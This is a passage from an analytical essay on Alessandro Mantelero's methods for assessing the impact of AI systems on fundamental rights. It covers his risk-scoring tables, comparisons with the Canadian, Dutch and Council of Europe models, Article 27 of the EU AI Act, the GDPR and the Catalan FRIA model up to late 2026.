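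He says the doll's history supports his ratings, because parents worried most about personal data and hacking, and Mattel withdrew the doll largely for those reasons. This is weak support, since he knew the outcome when he chose the ratings. He also had to assume what parents and other groups would have said if the makers had consulted them. The case shows that an assessor can complete the procedure, but not that the method would have spotted the problems in 2015.

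### When the product is a city district

In 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public development corporation, hired Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan a district on the city's lakefront. The plan covered transport, buildings, social services and citizen participation. Mantelero uses the project, which has since ended, to explain why assessing each system separately is not enough. A traffic sensor and a system for managing public services might each pass their own assessment, but a company that runs both learns far more about residents and gains more power over the area.

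He therefore wants an additional assessment of the whole project. Independent experts would interview residents and other people affected, and publish the results in plain language. This is close to the traditional HRIA that he had scaled down for consumer products. He doesn't rate the impact on any right in the Toronto case, because that would have taken extensive fieldwork. So he has not tested how to combine the separate ratings into one for the district.

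An integrated assessment would also cover who governs the district. Sidewalk Labs proposed an Urban Data Trust, whose five-member board would approve the collection and use of data there. Mantelero objects that this would hand public decisions to a private arrangement, and he wants elected bodies to keep control. Residents can't opt out of a street as easily as parents can decide not to buy a doll. Waterfront Toronto later dropped the proposed trust.

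### Canada, the Netherlands and HUDERIA

In his 2024 article, Mantelero criticises three other models for how they measure risk. Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire that adds up points for different features of an automated system. Mantelero objects that effects on rights account for at most 20 of the 126 points. A system could seriously harm a right and still get a modest total if the rest of the project looked safe. His own method avoids this by rating each right separately. The Canadian total is still useful in practice because officials can attach fixed duties to each range of scores.

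The Dutch model has assessors judge how seriously a system would interfere with a right, but Mantelero points out that the model leaves out probability. An assessor could then give a remote danger the same priority as one that is almost certain. The omission matters less when interference is part of the design, as when a city plans to search every benefit claimant's records and the intrusion into private life is therefore certain.

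Finally, Mantelero criticizes HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's model. The Council's *Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment of AI systems* (2021) explains that CAHAI's policy group decided to define an assessment method after the feasibility study of 2020. The detailed proposal that followed, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), used fixed bands for the number of people affected. Mantelero gives the example of a rare disease with 5,000 patients. An AI system that harmed all of them would fall into the lowest band, while his own exposure scale would put it in the highest.

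Mantelero is right that fixed bands underrate harm to small groups, but a share ignores how many people are harmed. A system that harms 4,000 people out of 5,000 gets the same exposure level as one that harms 4 million out of 5 million. The share also depends on how the assessor defines the population. A talking doll may put all of its owners at risk, but they are a tiny share of all children. An assessor could avoid both problems by reporting the number of people affected alongside the share.

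The Council of Europe adopted a HUDERIA methodology in November 2024. Assessors using it consider the scale, scope, probability and reversibility of harm, which are close to Mantelero's four variables. The general method leaves the detailed tools to a companion document, so it neither requires nor rules out the fixed bands he objected to.

### Would two teams reach the same ratings?

Mantelero rated the doll himself, and neither the paper nor the book reports a second team rating the same product. He sets exposure for freedom of thought at medium because many cultures accept the values in the doll's lines. Another assessor could argue that this acceptance affects how grave the harm is, and that exposure is very high because nearly every child who owns the doll will hear such lines. That change would raise the value in the likelihood table from 3 to 7.

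Some disagreements don't change the result in the final table, as with the two versions of the likelihood of harm to privacy. This is only because the table is coarse, which also means that it hides real improvements. Mantelero recommends that experts state how confident they are, how good and up to date their evidence is, and how far they agree. A regulator could then at least see that a "medium" was a compromise between "low" and "high", though not which rating was right. Only a trial with several teams could show how often ratings differ.

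The tables also involve value judgments. A very high probability combined with medium exposure gives 9, but a medium probability combined with very high exposure gives 7. Near-certain harm to some people therefore counts for more than possible harm to almost everyone. That may be a good rule, but Mantelero and Esposito don't explain it. They thank Maria Franca Norese, an operations researcher at their university, for advice on the design, but they don't derive the scores. They also let assessors modify the likelihood table for a particular system after feedback from experts and the people affected. This is risky when a company assesses its own product, since it could adjust the table until the result suited it. A regulator could require companies to settle the table before they start rating and to justify any later change.

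A smaller problem is that an assessor may count reversibility twice when rating severity. The top level of gravity includes irreversible harm, and effort measures how hard the harm is to reverse.

Still, the method rightly lets measures reduce severity as well as likelihood. A quick appeal doesn't make a wrong decision less likely, but it does make the decision easier to undo. If assessors gave credit only for lower likelihood, companies would have little reason to offer such remedies. In the doll case, the measures lower the gravity of the harm to privacy, but the effort needed to reverse the harm stays the same in all three areas. Mantelero therefore gives no example of a measure that makes harm easier to reverse, even though the measures include deleting recordings.

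### Questionnaires and automation

A scored questionnaire, such as the one in the 2025 tool FRIAct, can make results more consistent, because two teams that give the same answers get the same score. A small organisation can also complete one without hiring a human rights lawyer. But the questionnaire's designer decides in advance which harms matter and how much, and teams may still disagree about the answers, especially if a question asks whether an effect is "significant".

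Mantelero accepts questionnaires as an aid but not as the whole assessment. In his example of AI video surveillance, the effects depend on whether the cameras run continuously, whether they recognise faces, who receives the data, and whether they are installed on a high-crime street, in a school or at a border. A fixed list of questions can't cover every combination. In *Beyond Data*, Mantelero cites the American legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who prefers open questions because their author doesn't have to foresee each problem. Mantelero's own scoping questions are mostly open, and he expects assessors to add more for each project. A sensible compromise is to use a short checklist to find the rights at risk and then have experts examine those in depth, though this would still miss any right the checklist left out.

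The same dispute arises over software that carries out part of the assessment. The AI Act requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire template, "including through an automated tool". Mantelero argues that the assessment cannot be fully automated, because it depends on context and on expert knowledge of fundamental rights. The point about context is strong, since software cannot take account of a school's circumstances unless someone has found them out. The point about expertise is weaker now that AI systems can search and summarise case law quickly. His argument is against full automation, so it still allows for a tool that collects precedents, suggests rights the team has overlooked or points out inconsistent ratings, such as the mismatch in his own table for the doll.

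## The EU AI Act and the Catalan model, 2021–2026

That questionnaire belongs to Article 27 of the AI Act, which requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they use a high-risk AI system. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this duty. The European Parliament added it during the negotiations and placed it on the deployer, the organisation that uses a system in its own activity. The provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, has separate duties. The Commission and the Council pressed for a narrower version, and the text was shortened before the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. In much of his work since then, Mantelero has tried to show that the shortened text still requires a full assessment.

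### Product safety and "acceptable" risk

The Act treats AI much as EU law treats machinery or lifts. Legislators list the dangerous products, manufacturers check them before sale, and the law accepts some remaining danger. Mantelero argues that this approach gives too little weight to fundamental rights. The Act depends on a closed list of high-risk uses, so a harmful use missing from the list escapes most of the duties. The Commission can add to the list, but only after it notices the problem. An assessment that starts from people's rights can cover uses that legislators did not foresee.

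He does not find the approach surprising, because the law also tolerated some harm from new technology early in the industrial revolution in return for its future benefits. He accepts that this can be a reasonable strategy for a first law on AI, but he objects to applying it to rights. Under Article 9, a provider must reduce the remaining risk until it is "acceptable", so a high risk could remain if the expected benefits were large enough. He says the GDPR sets a firmer limit, because it rules out processing that poses a high risk unless a prevailing interest justifies it. The GDPR's wording is somewhat weaker than that, since it requires the organisation to consult the data protection authority. But the authority can then forbid the project, while under the AI Act most providers judge for themselves what is acceptable.

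Mantelero concludes that high risks to fundamental rights remain unacceptable even under the AI Act. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights ranks above ordinary legislation, and the Act contains no general exception to it, so a restriction on a right must still be necessary and proportionate, and must serve an interest that prevails under the balancing test. Saving money does not justify a restriction. For example, if a city tracks drivers in real time to manage traffic, even strong evidence that the system cuts costs neither reduces the intrusion nor justifies it. He also notes that Article 27, unlike Article 9, does not mention acceptability.

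This is convincing when a public body restricts a right by design. It is harder to apply when harm is only possible, because courts developed the balancing test for actual restrictions, and any diagnostic tool or human caseworker may sometimes make a discriminatory decision. Someone still has to decide how much of that risk counts as "high", which reintroduces some of the judgement about acceptability. The Charter also mainly binds public authorities, so a private insurer is more likely to face a claim under equality or data protection law.

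### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The first two groups need a FRIA for any use in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, except critical infrastructure. A private employer that buys a high-risk hiring tool does not normally need one, although the provider must consider the tool's effect on fundamental rights.

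The assessment has to set out:

- how the deployer will use the system in its own processes;
- for how long and how often;
- which people and groups the use is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's information;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaints procedure.

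The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the assessment when circumstances change. Parliament had wanted considerably more, as Mantelero's comparison of the texts shows:

| | Parliament's text | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | All deployers of Annex III systems, except in critical infrastructure | Public bodies, providers of public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance |
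| Reducing harm | A detailed plan for mitigating the harm identified | Measures for when the risks materialise |
| Vulnerable people | Specific risks to marginalised people and vulnerable groups | No separate mention in Article 27 |
| Participation | Involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible and give them six weeks to respond; optional for smaller firms | A recital says that deployers "could involve" them |

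Mantelero argues that the cuts do not make the assessment simpler. A deployer can't judge a risk without asking who is vulnerable to it, or manage the risk without a plan, so leaving these steps out of the text only makes it harder to know how to comply. He is right about what a good assessment needs, but a deployer that only fills in the six headings can argue that it has done what the law says.

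He also criticises the lack of transparency about results. This criticism applies mainly to banks and insurers, because public authorities must enter a summary of their FRIA in the EU's database of high-risk systems. However, the entries for policing and migration are in a section closed to the public.

Article 9 applies to every high-risk system, but it requires providers to address only the risks they can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Mantelero illustrates what this misses with a health screening programme in which the AI works correctly but the clinic's diagnostic instruments are poor. Together they produce more false results than either would alone, and only the clinic can discover this. The clinic also needs to know what the provider found. The Act requires providers to supply instructions that cover known risks, and it lets deployers rely on earlier assessments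 in similar cases. Mantelero would have preferred a clear duty for providers to disclose their own assessments of the effect on rights.

Providers will largely follow technical standards, and Mantelero thinks those standards should not cover fundamental rights. Standards bodies have little expertise in the subject, as the Commission has acknowledged, and he objects to a fixed procedure for the same reason he objects to a fixed questionnaire. He wants the AI Office and national authorities to publish guidance on method instead, as data protection authorities did for the DPIA. He would object less to a standard that described only the stages of an assessment.

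### When does a risk "materialise"?

Mantelero's most contestable argument concerns the last item in Article 27's list, the measures to be taken "in the case of the materialisation of those risks". He argues that a risk materialises when the deployer designs a particular use of the system, whereas most readers would take the phrase to mean what the deployer does once something has gone wrong. On his reading, if a public authority plans a chatbot to answer questions about family law, the risk of wrong or incomplete answers exists from the planning stage, and the authority must deal with it before anyone asks a question.

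He distinguishes the materialisation of a risk from the materialisation of harm. The risk of the atomic bomb, he says, became real during the experiments that produced it, and the harm came when it was used. He adds that the ordinary reading would make little sense in a preventive law, since deployers would have to plan remedies for harm but not act on risks they had foreseen. The FRIA must also take place before deployment. He also cites the drafting history of Article 7, on additions to the high-risk list, in which Parliament changed the "materialisation" of harm in early versions to "likelihood".

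The wording of Article 27 weighs against Mantelero's reading. "In the case of" introduces an event that may not happen, but on his reading the condition would be met whenever a deployer planned a use that carried a risk. A complaints procedure is also most useful after people have had a bad experience. Mantelero replies that complaints could concern earlier, similar systems or come from a public consultation on the plan, which is possible but strained. The change to Article 7 arguably supports the opposite conclusion, since legislators replaced "materialisation" with "likelihood" there but kept it in Article 27, probably because they saw a difference between the two terms. They had also removed Parliament's explicit mitigation plan from Article 27, which his reading would largely restore.

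His footnotes are also hard to reconcile. In one, he limits mitigation to measures that make harm less likely, because reducing its severity would mean accepting that some harm to a right will remain. But in his earlier example of the talking doll, the measures made the harm to privacy less severe. In another footnote, he accepts that some risk may remain and suggests compensation and complaints procedures for it. That position is close to the ordinary reading of the clause.

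Mantelero does not need this reading to justify prevention. A public body that foresees a serious violation of rights and goes ahead anyway may breach the Charter regardless of Article 27, and a private lender that does the same may breach equality law. But the ordinary reading leaves a gap, because Article 27 does not clearly require the deployer to reduce a foreseen risk before deployment.

### Filling the gaps with the GDPR

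Mantelero looks to the DPIA to cover some of what the AI Act leaves out. Article 35 of the GDPR applies to any high-risk use of personal data, whether or not the AI Act lists that use, and he argues that data protection authorities could now use Article 35 to require a DPIA very close to a FRIA. A private employer with an AI hiring tool would then have to assess discrimination properly, even though Article 27 of the AI Act does not cover that employer.

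The GDPR also provides fines for failing to carry out a DPIA. The original AI Act set no specific fine for breaching Article 27 and left penalties to the member states, which may decide how far to fine their own public authorities. Mantelero feared that some would exempt them, as Spain had done under its data protection law. But such exemptions also limit his solution, because Article 35 can't make up for the missing penalty where public bodies, the main targets of Article 27, are exempt from GDPR fines. A data protection authority could still order them to stop processing the data.

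The EU has since closed a small part of the gap. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, allows the AI Office to fine companies it directly supervises for breaching any applicable provision, including those without a specific fine. This power covers certain systems built on general-purpose models and AI within the largest online platforms, but it applies to a deployer only if the deployer belongs to the same corporate group as the provider. Town councils and ordinary banks remain subject to national penalties.

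For those platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires an assessment of systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Mantelero groups it with the GDPR and the AI Act as a law that makes companies assess risks in advance, and notes that its assessment also covers both severity and probability. But he places its standard nearer to the AI Act's acceptable risk than to the GDPR's firmer limit, because platforms need only take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find. By his general argument, such measures would not be enough if they left a serious and unjustified risk to free expression. The 2026 amendment made the DSA assessment more important by making it the starting point for examining AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines.

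### The Catalan model

In Catalonia, Mantelero applied his method to real projects. On 28 January 2025, the Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) presented a model for fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) to the Parliament of Catalonia. APDCAT calls it the first method of its kind in Europe to have been applied to specific cases. According to APDCAT, data protection officers from the DPD en xarxa network developed the model in a working group led by Mantelero.

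*Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) presents the method with its use cases, which come from education, staff management, health care and welfare. Mantelero's co-authors came from two Barcelona universities, the Spanish bank CaixaBank and the town council of Sant Feliu de Llobregat. The template follows the stages of his earlier method. The guide is meant for the design and development of AI as well as its use, so a provider can apply it to the part of its risk management that concerns rights.

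Assessing real cases is an advance on assessing the doll, which Mantelero did alone and in hindsight. A university or council knows things about its students or residents that he could only have guessed. The Catalan Data Protection Authority (2025) says in its entry for an international privacy award that the cases showed the importance of involving the organisation's own experts throughout, in a team that also understands AI, fundamental rights and risk management, but few small councils employ such a team.

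The cases are a weaker test of whether outsiders can use the model, because they came from the group that developed it and had Mantelero's help. He had also tested his four variables at expert workshops in Istanbul, Barcelona and Ankara between 2022 and 2024. He reports positive feedback but does not say whether participants who rated the same system agreed with each other.

The award entry lists the Catalan government, various Catalan institutions and the Basque and Croatian data protection authorities as having adopted the model. Croatia's authority has published the guide in Croatian. In ARA's *The Catalan model that should prevent AI from violating your rights*, APDCAT's head, Meritxell Borràs, goes further, saying that some countries have taken up the model as their own. APDCAT has also presented it in Brazil, Gibraltar and Georgia, which does not mean it was adopted there. An authority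 that adopts the model may only recommend it, so the entry's list gives little idea of how many organisations have completed an assessment with it.

Two later tools may make the Catalan model easier to use. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments in one 64-page document. It first covers the project, its data and the AI system, then whether each assessment is necessary, and then the data protection principles in detail. Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that APDCAT has also released a free desktop program that rates four risk indicators for each affected right. Mantelero objects only to full automation, so he could accept such a program if people still supply the judgements.

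### Who gets a say

Mantelero calls participation the underdeveloped part of the FRIA. A recital says deployers "could involve" affected groups, independent experts and civil society, but it doesn't require them to. It also leaves open how to identify the affected groups and who may speak for them, both questions from his work on group privacy. He suggests that national law or general human rights obligations might still require participation in some cases.

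The GDPR could also help here, because Article 35 requires an organisation carrying out a DPIA to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". That wording is weak, but stronger than "could". The combined Catalan template has a heading for these views, so a deployer that uses it at least has to consider whether to seek them.

The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) called on the Commission to hold a meaningful public consultation on the Article 27 questionnaire and to publish guidance on carrying out a FRIA. In December 2025 the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published their own guidance. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) warns against reducing the assessment to a checklist and describes the assessment as a way to organise discussion of a system's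 harmful effects.

Mantelero agrees about checklists and also wants guidance on method. He regrets that the Act dropped Parliament's reference to vulnerable groups, and his own method includes vulnerability in rating the gravity of harm. There is a difference of emphasis over who should lead. He insists that a FRIA is an expert assessment that the people affected can inform, whereas an organisation that sees it mainly as a discussion would say those people need some influence over the result. His approach makes the analysis more likely to be legally sound, but experts who consult only when they see a need may overlook a harm that residents or benefit claimants would have mentioned at once.

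### The position in late 2026

Deployers do not yet have to carry out a FRIA under Article 27. The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

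The Act will apply to systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly after it. This exemption also covers further copies of the same model. A bank that starts using a credit-scoring system in 2028 therefore appears to be exempt from Article 27 if the vendor first sold that system in 2027 and has not significantly changed its design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

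The Omnibus also lets deployers refer to their DPIA, or copy parts of it, instead of repeating the work in the FRIA. This saves effort where the two overlap, as in the description of the system. But it may carry into the FRIA the habit Mantelero criticised in DPIAs of treating every right as an aspect of data protection.

The AI Office's questionnaire was still a draft in November 2026. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invited comments on it, which partly provides the consultation that ENNHRI wanted. The standards are further behind. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

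Mantelero's (2026) advice for researchers with EU funding, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, covers how to combine a FRIA with an ethics assessment, how to analyse and manage risks, and the role of participation. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes a scale with four levels for each right, no numerical scores and no averaging across rights. Mantelero used numbers in his 2021 tables and allowed an average in *Beyond Data*, but in his 2024 article he recommended descriptive labels and rejected combined scores, because less harm to one right cannot compensate for more harm to another. Rijo's headline attributes the method to the Commission. The Commission's research department did publish the note, but with a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance and creates no new obligations.
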